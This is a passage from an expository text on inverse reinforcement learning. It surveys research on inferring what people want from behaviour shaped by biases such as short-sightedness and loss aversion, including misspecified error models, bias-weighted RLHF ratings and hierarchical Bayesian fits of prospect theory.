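Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) made the best-known attempt to learn a shared planner. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, they asked whether a neural network could learn both how a person errs and what they want at the same time. Their basic assumption was that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments.

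They pointed out that this leaves the reversal open. It does not rule out the indifferent planner either, because each of their environments was different, so a planner could store one policy for each and ignore values. Rohin Shah later told the podcast host Daniel Filan that this was why he could not formally define "the same planner". In the code, it meant using one neural network for every environment and relying on the tendency of such networks to learn simple functions.

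Shah and colleagues therefore also assumed either that the observer knows the person's reward function in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

They tested both on gridworlds, which here were maps of 14 by 14 squares, with walls on up to half the squares and non-zero rewards on seven. A simulated walker could step in four directions or stay put, and a step sometimes slipped sideways. One kind of walker was optimal. Two were hyperbolic discounters, one naive like Alice and one sophisticated like Beth. A myopic walker planned only a few steps ahead, an overconfident one underestimated the risk of slipping, and an underconfident one overestimated it. Each of these six also had a noisy version, for twelve kinds in all. The observer received 8,000 policies from one kind of walker at a time, each on its own map.

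The planner was a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate a standard algorithm for computing optimal plans. A computer can adjust the network step by step until its output matches the observed behaviour, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards instead.

When some rewards were known, the observer trained the network on 7,000 maps until it reproduced the walker's policies from the true rewards. Then she froze the network and searched for the rewards that would make it reproduce the policies on the other 1,000 maps.

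When the rewards were unknown, the method first trained the network to imitate 7,000 simulated policies of an optimal walker. It then used the network to make a first guess at the rewards behind the 8,000 observed policies, and adjusted the network and the rewards together. The method assumed near-optimality only to set a starting point, in the hope that the adjustments would lead to a nearby, slightly biased planner rather than a reversed one.

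To score an inferred reward function, Shah and colleagues computed the optimal plan for it and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward that plan earned. For comparison, they used networks trained to imitate an optimal or a noisily rational walker. The middle columns average their results for the six walkers of each kind, and the last column gives the averages they report.

| Observer's planner | Walkers without noise | Walkers with noise | All twelve |
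|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisily rational | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
| Learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Learned with neither | 3% | 3% | 2.6% |

Learning the planner did best overall, but less clearly than the last column suggests. For the six walkers without noise, it did no better than assuming optimality, although five of them were biased. Much of the gain came from not having to know in advance whether a walker was noisy. An observer who knew this and chose the better of the two standard assumptions each time would have averaged about 86 percent, almost the same as learning from a near-optimal start.

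Learning from known rewards helped most clearly with noisy hyperbolic discounters. It raised the score to about 99 percent for both the naive and the sophisticated walker, compared with 77 and 75 percent when assuming noisy rationality. For the noisy overconfident walker, however, it did worse than assuming noisy rationality (79 against 84 percent).

Shah told Filan that he had expected known rewards to help much more than they did. The paper suggests that starting from the assumption that walkers are near-optimal was correct and useful for most of these walkers, and the method with known rewards did not use that assumption. Shah also said that a good score mostly required finding the single best square on the map. A biased walker usually ends up there too, so an observer could do well without understanding the bias.

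### Predicting actions without recovering rewards

With neither assumption, the observer recovered 2.6 percent of the possible reward, roughly what she would get by guessing the rewards at random, since positive and negative squares tended to cancel out. Yet this version predicted behaviour best for all twelve walkers. To test this, Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the rewards where they were, and used each learned planner and reward function to predict the walker's next action. For the optimal walker, the version with neither assumption predicted 72.4 percent of actions, compared with 63.6 percent for the near-optimal start and 62.0 percent for known rewards.

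The relabelling argument explains how this can happen. Training had found a planner and a set of rewards that together produced the walker's behaviour, but the rewards produced it only with that planner. An optimal planner given the same rewards heads for the wrong squares.

In the same experiment, Shah and colleagues also inferred rewards with an exact planning algorithm in place of the network. For the optimal walker, it recovered 98.1 percent of the possible reward but predicted only 25.7 percent of actions, while random guessing among the five actions would get 20 percent right. They point out that several actions are often equally good, which makes high accuracy hard to reach, but this affects every method. Choosing among these error models by predictive accuracy would have meant rejecting the exact planner in favor of a model that recovered almost no reward.

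Predictive accuracy is also weak evidence about rewards when the data come from real people. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. Their model has one reward function and several planners that look different distances ahead, which it mixes according to the situation. It predicted 64.7 percent of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8 percent of the drivers', compared with 54.9 and 62.9 percent for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. A network that only copied behaviour, with no reward function, predicted better than either (68.9 and 79.4 percent).

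Limited foresight clearly describes these participants better. We can't tell whether assuming limited foresight brought the inferred rewards closer to the truth, because nobody knows how much each participant cared about the points the tasks awarded. The rewards from the two methods correlate at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, which is somewhat reassuring, although both could contain the same mistake.

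### What the approximate planner cost

Learning a planner required a network, and the network planned only approximately. For the optimal walker, the exact algorithm's 98.1 percent fell to 86.9 percent with the network learned from known rewards. Even for the naive and sophisticated walkers without noise, the exact algorithm recovered 96 to 97 percent, although it contained no bias of any kind, and the network that had learned their biases recovered 91 to 92 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the approximation had cost more than the learning gained. They recommended a middle course between flexible learning and built-in knowledge of human biases. (The exact algorithm was no general solution, since it recovered under 9 percent for the noisy version of the optimal walker and 71.9 percent on average over all twelve.)

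Later work has removed most of that loss. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) skip the planner and train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using tasks with known rewards as examples. On the same gridworlds, with 5,000 maps for training and 2,000 for checking, their method came close to the maximum score for every kind of walker. They suspect that the earlier method lost accuracy by first learning an approximate planner and then working backwards through it.

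Another test used much stranger behaviour, with a simulated robot arm that drew circles around the mirror image of its true goal. After training on 1,280 tasks with known goals, the network inferred rewards that brought the arm, on average, 93 percent of the way to the right place. Training on the true rewards achieved 96 percent, while methods that imitate the demonstrator moved the arm further away. This is an application of the relabelling argument. If a planner errs consistently and its errors can be undone, enough known cases will reveal how to undo them, however strange they are. But the method needs many known cases. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled observations for each, the average fell from 93 percent to 50.

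Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the method does as well as the behaviour allows, given enough data. One condition is that people behave the same way in training and in use. A network trained on mirror-image demonstrations would presumably place the goal on the wrong side of the table if someone reached straight for it.

Outside simulations, researchers also rarely know people's true rewards, except in games with an agreed goal, such as chess. Filan mentions a trick from economics, paying people in lottery tickets. In standard theory, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one, however the person feels about the prize. But this fixes the reward function by making a normative assumption about how people should value a chance of winning.

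### Substitutes for near-optimality

Other researchers have tried to use some other fact about how people choose in place of both known rewards and a near-optimal person.

One substitute is a limit on how badly each person does. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, consider several imperfect people who share one reward function. For each of them, the observer states a bound ε and keeps only the reward functions r that satisfy

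(best possible return under r) − (her return under r) ≤ ε

Each new person can only shrink the set of candidate reward functions. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can come close to the correct one even if nobody in the group is near-optimal, provided that their behaviour is varied enough to rule out the wrong candidates. A tight bound on how far someone falls short of optimal rules out −R, since a person who does well under R normally does badly under −R. It does not rule out a reward function that values everything equally, because everybody is optimal under it, so the observer needs a further rule for choosing within the set. She also needs some prior knowledge of people's goals to set the bounds. For example, she can't say that a surgeon is at most slightly worse than the best without a fair idea of what the surgeon is trying to do.

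Improvement over time is another substitute. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a person who starts out ignorant and gets better, and their results depend on which mistakes she keeps making. If she is a "no-regret" learner, her average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. Watching her choices then reveals her best action, but doesn't reliably show how she values the others. For example, someone who always takes the first option makes no mistakes if that option is worth 1 and the others nothing, but also makes none if all the options are worth the same.

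A noisily rational learner reveals much more, because she keeps choosing worse options and how often she chooses each option reflects its value. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that rewards inferred from these frequencies become accurate on average as the choices accumulate, if she learns fast enough and the observer knows how noisy her choices are. The inference works only if she is noisily rational, and they acknowledge that this assumption does not account for the limits of human reasoning.

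Pooling can be informative when the planner is more restricted. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) considers experts who want the same thing but plan different distances ahead, so that their planners differ only in a discount factor. If the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, there may be no reward function that reproduces everyone's behaviour, in which case she will notice her mistake. If there is one, it is unique up to a constant, but it may still be wrong. In the paper's experiments with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors fitted the behaviour. A relabelled reward function can fit only if the planner is flexible enough to undo the relabelling, and a planner with one adjustable number per person usually isn't.

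This requires assuming that everyone wants the same thing. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives each agent a separate reward function and pools their data through a small number of shared dimensions, but it assumes that all the agents are noisily rational. None of these studies learns an unknown planner from real people who want different things, which is the case a population prior is meant for.

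An observer can also intervene rather than only watch. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, imagine someone who learns by trying options but misperceives the results. If she notices only half of her successes, options that work 80 and 60 percent of the time seem to her to work 40 and 30 percent of the time. She then behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose options really do work at those lower rates, so an observer can't tell the two apart from their choices alone.

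An observer can test for confirmation bias by making a person's favoured option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person gives it up, while someone who discounts evidence against her existing beliefs keeps choosing it. The same test can be useless for identifying the person who misses half her successes, because she sees failures correctly and gives up too. The observer also has to know beforehand how each type would respond, so the test selects between two planners the observer has already listed.

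### From one person's tasks to a population

Shah and colleagues shared a planner across tasks but not across people. They trained each network on a single kind of walker, so their results do not show what would happen if naive, sophisticated and overconfident walkers were mixed. They considered it a very strong assumption that even one person plans the same way across tasks, since a person may use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

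The assumption of a shared planner is even stronger across people than across tasks. Alice and Beth have similar tastes, and they eat different lunches only because Beth foresees temptation and Alice does not. A deterministic planner turns the same reward function into the same route, so an observer who assumed that Alice and Beth shared one would wrongly conclude that they want different lunches.

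## What a slightly wrong error model costs

An observer who assumes that Alice and Beth share a planner is nearly right about how each of them chooses but still gets their tastes wrong. An error model drawn from a whole population will fit most individuals only roughly, so its usefulness depends on whether a small mistake about how someone chooses leads to only a small mistake about what she wants.

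Experiments suggest that it often does, but proofs show that it doesn't have to. Much of the disagreement depends on which reward functions the observer considers.

### Biases as changes to a planning rule

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, ran an early systematic test on simulated people. They started from the Bellman update, a standard way to calculate the best plan. It gives each situation s a value V(s), the total reward a person can expect from there on, and improves these values by repeating one step:

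V_new(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V_old(s′)]

For each action a, the planner adds the immediate reward r to the value of each situation s′ that might follow, discounted by a factor γ, and averages these sums, weighted by the probabilities P. It then keeps the highest average. After enough repetitions, the values settle and show which action is best in each situation.

A person can go wrong in any part of this formula, and Chan and colleagues changed one part at a time.

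| Bias | Change to the update |
|---|---|
| Noise | Better actions get more weight, but the best one does not always win |
| Illusion of control | Likely outcomes seem more certain than they are |
| Optimism or pessimism | Good or bad outcomes seem more probable than they are |
| Prospect-theory bias | Large gains and losses shrink, and losses have their own weight |
| Attention to peaks | The best single moment counts, not the sum of all rewards |
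| Short-sightedness | γ is too low, later rewards lose value hyperbolically, or the repetitions stop after a few steps |

Each bias had an adjustable strength. The simulated people faced 20 random decision problems, each with 10 situations and two actions. Three of the situations gave a reward, and each reward could take one of four values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The observer watched up to 30 actions in a row and used Bayes' rule to calculate the exact probability of every reward function. The exact calculation avoided the approximate planning that had made Shah and colleagues' neural network much less accurate.

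Chan and colleagues scored the observer by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to the true reward function. Before seeing any behaviour, she gives each of the 64 reward functions a probability of 1/64, for a loss of 4.2. A lower loss means she has learned something. If she becomes confident in a wrong reward function and gives the true one a probability of 1 in 1,000, her loss rises to 6.9, which is worse than before she saw any behaviour.

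### Mistakes that reveal tastes

When the observer knew the person's bias and its exact strength, the values of some biased people were easier to infer than those of perfectly rational people. Given enough data, this held for at least one setting of every bias except the prospect-theory one. Chan and colleagues found similar results on a small grid with holes to avoid and two rewards to collect.

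Their driving task shows how a mistake can be informative. A driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, which contains two slower cars, while keeping up her speed. She has one of four reward functions, which differ only in how much she minds slowing down. When she plans seven steps ahead, she merges between the two cars whichever reward function she has, so an observer can infer almost nothing about how much she values speed. When she plans only three or five steps ahead, she still merges if she cares little about speed, but if she cares a lot, she goes off the road to overtake the car in front. Only a driver who cares a lot about speed makes this mistake, so it is evidence of her preference.

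The observer initially gave each reward function a probability of 25 percent. After watching a driver with a horizon of three steps, she typically gave the true one about 50 percent. With five steps the figure was 44 percent, and with seven it was still 25.

Noise can help for a similar reason. Suppose one option is worth a positive amount θ and the other is worth nothing. A rational person always takes the first, whether θ is 1 or 1,000. If she is noisily rational, the log odds that she takes it are θ/σ, where σ is the noise level. An observer who knows σ can therefore work out θ from how often she takes the worthless option, but without σ he learns only which option she prefers.

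These results are less encouraging for a population prior than they may sound. Chan and colleagues compared each bias at the setting that most helped inference. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. For the illusion of control, the best setting was the opposite bias, in which a person treats all possible outcomes as almost equally likely. A biased person's values are easier to infer than a rational person's only with a precise model of the bias, which general knowledge of people is unlikely to provide.

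### Treating bias as noise

Chan and colleagues then gave the observer the wrong error model. She assumed that everyone was noisily rational, with one fixed noise level, when they had the other biases. Her inferences became so poor that she could have done better by keeping her initial probabilities.

On the grid, for instance, a walker who looks at most four steps ahead sees only one of the two rewards and heads for it. The observer assumes the walker has weighed both and concludes that the chosen reward can't be worth much less than the other.

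Chan and colleagues also tried error models that contained the right bias at the wrong strength. In many cases these did much better than models that assumed noisy rationality. It even helped an observer to assume the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as a low γ for a walker who plans only a fixed number of steps ahead.

This is the paper's most useful result for a population prior. Psychologists can often say that people tend to be short-sighted but not how short-sighted a given person is, and here the general fact was useful by itself. But each simulated person had only one bias, and the observer knew which one, while real people have several at once.

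### When the reward error stays in proportion

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) looks for a general rule connecting the two kinds of error. It measures the error in the assumed planner by its KL divergence from the real one. This is the average amount by which the assumed planner underestimates the log probability of the person's actions, and it is zero if the two planners behave identically.

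Their first result is that whenever actions can vary continuously, a real planner can be almost identical to the assumed one and still lead the observer to a badly wrong reward function. They can construct such a planner for any assumed planner and any set of observed actions.

Their example amounts to someone setting a dial between 0 and 1. She likes low settings if θ, a parameter of her reward function, is near 0, and high settings if it is near 1. The observer sees her choose exactly 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But suppose people who like low settings are a billion times more likely than the observer thinks to choose a setting in a tiny interval around 1. If that interval is a trillionth of the dial's length, they still choose a setting in it less than once in a thousand times, so the observer's model describes their choices almost perfectly. Yet a person who chooses exactly 1 probably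 likes low settings.

Such a person is unlikely to exist. Hong and colleagues point out that the construction places the quirk at exactly the actions the observer happens to have seen, which would seldom occur in real data.

Their second result is positive, and it requires the planners to be strongly log-concave in the reward. Roughly, the log probability of any action, plotted against the reward parameters, must be a single hill that curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. If raising the value of chocolate has already made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make her choose vanilla more often. Under this condition,

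average of (inferred reward − true reward)² ≤ (2/c) · KL divergence

With plenty of data, the assumed planner at the true reward fits the person's behaviour worse than her real planner does, by exactly the KL divergence between the two. No reward can make the assumed planner fit better than the real one, so moving from the true reward to the inferred reward, which fits best, improves the fit by at most that divergence. If the fit has curvature at least c, a reward at distance d from the inferred one fits worse by at least cd²/2. The true reward is therefore within √(2D/c) of the inferred one, where D is the KL divergence.

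Ordinary behaviour can violate the condition. Hong and colleagues describe a walker on a three-by-three grid for whom going up is best when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. If she goes up, the parameter may be in either range, and a small error in the planner could switch the observer's estimate from one range to the other.

The guarantee can also be too weak to matter. For a person who discounts the future at a slightly different rate from the one assumed, Hong and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most

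2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · |γ₁ − γ₂| / [(1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)]

With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to about 167. An observer who assumed the person chose completely at random would have a divergence of at most 1.6. The formula shows that the error shrinks in proportion to the gap between the discount factors, but it guarantees very little until that gap is extremely small.

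The case for optimism therefore depends more on the experiments. On three small maps, Hong and colleagues varied how short-sighted a simulated walker was, or how far she underestimated the risk of slipping. The error in the inferred reward rose steadily with the error in the assumed planner, and no small error in the planner produced a disastrous error in the reward. They then recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer's estimate of the pad's position improved as her assumed planner shifted from near-perfect play towards how these people played.

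That test rather favoured the observer. Her error model improved by mixing in more and more of the players' actual behaviour, so every change made it more accurate, whereas a psychologist who improves a theory of human error may fix one part and leave another wrong. Hong and colleagues also combined the 10 players into a single policy, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model of the group would have worked for each player.

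### Which mistakes noisy rationality survives

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked exactly which mistakes an error model can contain without misleading the observer. Let f be the planner she assumes and g the one the person really has. The person's reward function is R, so the observer sees the policy g(R), and she looks for a reward function R′ that explains it, with f(R′) = g(R). The assumed planner f is robust to misspecification with g if every R′ she could find in this way is close enough to R, whatever R is. (The definition also requires that f and g differ, that f can produce any policy that g does, and that f gives a good answer when it is correct.)

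How close R and R′ need to be depends on the use. Under a lenient standard, they only need to make the same policies best. A strict standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the best policy turns out to be unavailable.

By the lenient standard, noisy rationality is robust to any planner that, in each situation, takes every action at least occasionally and the best action more often than any other. The observer can therefore be wrong about the size of a person's lapses, their causes and how they vary between situations. This condition separates harmless biases from harmful ones more clearly than the simulations do. A commuter who takes a wrong turning one day in three still meets it, but Alice doesn't, because she usually goes in when she reaches the donut shop, and neither does the driver whose habit keeps her on the slower road.

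By the strict standard, noisy rationality is robust only to a wrong noise level, σ. Doubling σ doubles all the inferred rewards, which leaves their order unchanged. The assumption that people choose perfectly is not robust to any mistake by either standard.

These standards are all-or-nothing. Skalse and Abate found that an almost correct discount factor need not lead to an almost correct reward function, though they had supposed a year earlier that it would.

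### Discount factors that almost match

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure partial success with a distance between reward functions that ignores reward shaping and rescaling. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. If each reward function is pictured as an arrow, the distance depends on the angle between the two arrows.

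Hong and colleagues compared reward functions by the squared difference between their parameters, which can mislead. Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant can produce a huge difference without changing the preferences it represents, while two reward functions with tiny parameters can differ very little by this measure even if they represent exactly opposite preferences.

Using the new distance, Skalse and Abate proved that if the observer's discount factor is even slightly wrong, her inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one, a distance that corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. The same holds if she is wrong about where the person believes actions lead. Both results apply to perfect choosers as well as noisy ones, and to nearly any planner that discounts exponentially.

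Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the mechanism with a map of three places, to which the following numbers are an invented addition. Erin can go straight home, which is worth 0, or stop at a cafe first. Stopping brings a reward x when she arrives at the cafe and a reward y when she gets home from there, so its value is x + γy. She is noisily rational with σ = 1, and she stops 62 percent of the time, so the log odds are 0.5. Her real discount factor is 0.95, but the observer assumes 0.94. The observer needs rewards that satisfy

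x + 0.94y = 0.5

In one solution, the cafe is worth 0.5 and the walk home 0. In another, the cafe is worth 94.5 and the walk home −100. Both fit Erin's behaviour perfectly. But with her real discount factor, the second solution gives stopping at the cafe a value of 94.5 − 95 = −0.5. An assistant that used these rewards with her real discount factor would send her straight home, against her preference.

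If the assistant kept the wrong discount factor, it would still let Erin stop, because the two mistakes cancel out. Rewards inferred with a faulty planner can work well with that planner but badly with any other, as happened with Shah and colleagues' simulated walkers. A new map can cause failures even when the planner is correct. If Erin could stay at the cafe all day, an assistant using the second solution would strongly recommend it. Skalse and Abate prove that no standard error model can rule out such failures when the environment changes.

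Two reward functions can also produce the same behaviour under one belief about where actions lead but favour opposite actions under another. In another of their examples, a walker steps to the right but may land directly to the right or on either diagonal, with equal probability. One reward function could assign 1 to each of these landings. Another could assign −1 to landing directly to the right and 2 to each diagonal. Both average 1, so they produce the same behaviour. If steps never slip, going right is best under the first and going left is best under the second.

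Most people would immediately see that the second explanation of Erin's behaviour is absurd, because they know roughly what cafes and walks home are worth. If the observer assumes that no single reward is larger than 10, a mistake of 0.01 in the discount factor can change the value of stopping by at most 0.1, too little to reverse a preference of 0.5. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible reward functions may avoid their negative results, as long as the limits do not exclude the true reward function.

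This largely reconciles the proofs with the experiments. Chan and colleagues allowed only four values for each of three rewards, and in Hong and colleagues' experiments the observer had to infer a single number, so neither setup left much room for huge rewards that cancel out. An observer of real people would need similar limits, so she has to know something about what people commonly want as well as how they commonly err.

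Knowledge of this kind leads to an average-case guarantee. Suppose the reward functions the observer considers likely include those of 99 percent of people, and her error model is robust for every function in this set. Skalse and Abate show that if she always chooses a reward function from the set when one fits, she will be right about at least 99 percent of people. The guarantee does not cover the remaining 1 percent.

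Skalse and Abate also prove that, for any planner whose behaviour changes smoothly with its rewards, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can reverse the inferred values. They acknowledge that the proof only shows this for reward functions close to zero. Someone who barely cares about any outcome chooses almost at random, so a tiny change can make her look as if she had the opposite tastes. Under noisy rationality, someone who cares a great deal but chooses very erratically behaves in the same way, and misreading her could do more harm than misreading someone who is nearly indifferent.

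Whether a similar result holds for hyperbolic discounters like Alice and Beth is a question that Skalse and Abate left open.

### Giving less weight to doubtful ratings

Companies that train language models on human judgements face the same problem on a large scale. They usually assume that a rater is noisily rational about which of two answers is better:

P(she prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [r(1) − r(2)]))

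Here r is an answer's quality score, and β, the rationality parameter, is the inverse of the noise level σ. (This β is unrelated to the β of present bias.) Companies then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. They normally use one β for every rating, which treats all mistakes as noise.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead give each rating its own β. A second language model, the judge, reads the question, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The rating then gets

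β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (t − D)))

where t is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. In their larger experiment, t was 0.4 and k was 30. A rating with D = 0.3 therefore gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets a β of 0.05. When β is close to zero, the rating hardly affects the scores, because the formula treats the rater as if she had tossed a coin.

Suppose four people compare a correct answer with a tempting wrong one, and three prefer the wrong one. If all four have the same β, the wrong answer scores higher, and changing β only changes by how much. This is in line with Skalse and Abate's result that noisy rationality is robust to a wrong noise level but not to a bias that makes the worse option more popular. If the person who chose correctly has a β of 0.95 and the others have 0.05 each, the correct choice outweighs the other three (0.95 against 3 × 0.05), and the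 correct answer scores about 2.5 points higher.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on two collections of questions designed to provoke biases. The smaller has 205 questions and covers eight biases. One is the conjunction fallacy, in which people think it more probable that a woman is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. The larger has about 29,000 questions and covers 29 biases. They reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one, and simulated the ratings, usually with three biased ratings for every correct one. On the larger collection, the language model chose the correct answer 42.4 percent of the time before this training, and afterwards it scored as follows:

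| Biased ratings per correct rating | One β for all ratings | Adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

On the smaller collection, adjusting β gave a score of 49.2 percent, compared with about 10 percent for a single β. The untrained model scored about 41 percent, and with only 21 test questions, the gain from about 41 to 49.2 percent could be due to chance.

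The judge has to assess the rater's answer as well as the question. When Horter and colleagues lowered β based on the question alone, the score on the smaller collection fell to 9.4 percent, because correct and biased ratings lost the same weight. Someone who avoids the conjunction fallacy on a question that most people get wrong provides especially useful information, and the full method keeps that information.

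The method doesn't model how a bias works, such as how far or in which direction anchoring moves an estimate, and it can only ignore a biased rating, not correct it. In that sense the error model is still wrong, but it requires much less knowledge than a model of each bias would. It does need a judge that can tell which ratings are errors. For 21 of the 29 biases, the judge was right more than 85 percent of the time, and the score rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a single β. For the four biases where the judge was right less than 55 percent of the time, the score rose by at most one point.

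Horter and colleagues also had to check the direction of the judge's scores against known answers, because for some biases in the larger collection the judge systematically rated the correct answer as the more biased one. They used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse the scores. They could do so because each question came with an answer key, which served much the same purpose as the one person whose known preference settled how to read the other 99.

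Ratings of everyday answers have no such key. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer, but say they do so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That defence is good for the conjunction fallacy, which breaks a law of probability, but weaker for the sunk cost fallacy, which is also in their smaller collection. A rater may favour advice to finish restoring an old boat even though a new one would now cost less. She may be swayed by the money already spent, or she may care about finishing what she started. A judge that has learned to recognise the fallacy would probably discount her rating in both cases.

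## Fitting individual attitudes to risk with help from a population

The judge in Horter and colleagues' method could discount a rating that looked biased, but it could not work out how biased a particular rater was. Psychologists and economists who study risky choice try to do this by estimating a separate error model for each person. Where a person's own choices leave the model uncertain, they use what they have learned from other people's choices. This is the most developed use of a population prior on real people. Most of this work relies on prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 and revised in 1992.

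### Prospect theory

Prospect theory describes how people evaluate options with uncertain outcomes. A person compares each outcome with a reference point, often what she already has, and sees it as a gain or a loss. She then distorts both the amounts and the probabilities.

The value function converts amounts into subjective value:

v(x) = x^α for a gain of x

v(−y) = −λ · y^α for a loss of y

When α is below 1, each extra euro matters less than the one before. The parameter λ measures loss aversion. If λ is 2, losing €50 matters twice as much as winning €50.

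The weighting function converts a probability p into the weight it has in her decision:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

When γ is below 1, unlikely outcomes get too much weight and likely ones too little. A higher δ raises the whole curve, which makes gambling for gains more attractive. For simple gambles, the value of an option is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by its weight. The person then chooses between options by noisy rationality, where a higher θ means less noise.

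*Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models* (Scheibehenne and Pachur, 2014) fitted this model to the choices 64 people made between lotteries. On average, α was 0.53 and, for gains, γ was 0.68 and δ was 0.95. Someone with these parameters treats a 1 percent chance as 4 percent and a 90 percent chance as 81 percent. She values a 90 percent chance of €100 at 9.3 and a 10 percent chance of €1,000 at 6.8, so she prefers the first, although the second pays €10 more on average.

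Treating a 1 percent chance as 4 percent is presumably a mistake, but caring less about the thousandth euro than about the first may just be a taste. Economists disagree about which of the two loss aversion is. We will assume for now that it is a mistake.

### Valuing a guitar from a coin flip

Grace doesn't mind whether or not she takes a coin flip that either wins her $100 or costs her her guitar. Leaving aside α and the probability weights, the gain and the loss must balance, so if the guitar is worth g to her,

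λ · g = 100

This equation has two unknowns, like the one that linked the pleasure of a donut to the discount factor. Grace's true loss aversion, λ, is 1, so the guitar is worth $100 to her. If her λ were the typical 2, the guitar would be worth $50, because losing it would count double.

An observer who had also watched her gamble for money might have noticed that she treats gains and losses alike. If he weighted her choices and the population average equally, he would use a λ of 1.5 and value the guitar at $67. An assistant acting on this estimate would sell it for $80, and Grace would be $20 worse off.

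Ignoring the population would have been better for Grace, but loss aversion is hard to measure in one person. In the usual task, people accept or reject a series of 50–50 gambles, such as one in which they win $20 or lose $10. Walasek and Stewart state their conclusion in their title, *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual's Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task*. The value function suggests one difficulty, which is that the λ inferred from a choice depends on α. A person who is just willing to risk $50 for an equal chance of winning $100 has a λ of 2 if α is 1, but 1.4 if α is 0.5.

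Loss aversion can appear even when λ is 1, as Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011) found in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory*. For example, if α is 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses, losing $100 weighs about 1.6 times as much as winning $100. For this reason, Scheibehenne and Pachur used one α for both gains and losses.

The weighting function can have a similar effect. In their data, the average λ was only 1.30, but the average δ for losses was 2.38. With those settings, a 50 percent chance of losing gets a weight of 0.70, and a 50 percent chance of winning gets 0.49. Together with λ, this makes losses in a coin flip count about 1.9 times as much as gains. An observer who used the λ of 1.30 but left out the weighting function would badly underestimate how much these people avoid losses.

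### Estimating the person and the population together

In a hierarchical model, each person has her own parameters, which generate her choices. A population distribution, with an average μ and a spread τ, generates everyone's parameters. The analyst knows neither beforehand and estimates both from the same data. For λ alone, the procedure is:

1. Assign a broad prior to μ and τ.
2. Propose values for μ and τ, and a λ for every person.
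3. Calculate how probable those λs are under the proposed distribution, and how probable each person's choices are under her λ.
4. Multiply these probabilities by the prior. The result is proportional to the probability of the whole proposal, given the data.
5. Repeat for many proposals and average them according to their probability.

In symbols, for n people,

P(μ, τ, λ₁, …, λₙ | choices) ∝ P(μ, τ) · Πᵢ P(λᵢ | μ, τ) · P(choicesᵢ | λᵢ)

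A computer can't try every combination, so it draws a random sample in which probable combinations appear more often. Scheibehenne and Pachur drew 40,000.

Everyone's choices affect the estimate of the population, and the population then affects the estimate for each person. If both levels follow bell curves, the result has a simple form:

estimate = M + B · (z − M), where B = A / (A + σ²)

Here M is the population average, z is the estimate from the person's own choices, A is the variance between people, and σ² is the variance that noise adds to z. Pulling z towards M is called shrinkage. Grace's estimate moved halfway to M because A and σ² were equal. With four times as many choices from her, σ² would fall to a quarter, B would rise to 0.8, and the observer would use a λ of 1.2 and value the guitar at $83. With a quarter as many choices, he would use a λ of 1.8 and value it at $56.

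If A is zero, everyone has the same planner, which is what the observer of Carol and the 99 others assumed. If A is huge, other people's choices are irrelevant. A hierarchical model estimates where the population lies between these extremes. It could represent Alice and Beth as different kinds of planner if the analyst included a parameter for what separates them.

Some assumptions stay fixed however much data the analyst collects. The model assumes that people want more money rather than less, and Scheibehenne and Pachur limited θ to values from 0 to 5. Someone who reliably picked the worse lottery would need a negative θ, but the model would estimate hers as close to zero, as if she were choosing at random.

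### What pooling gained

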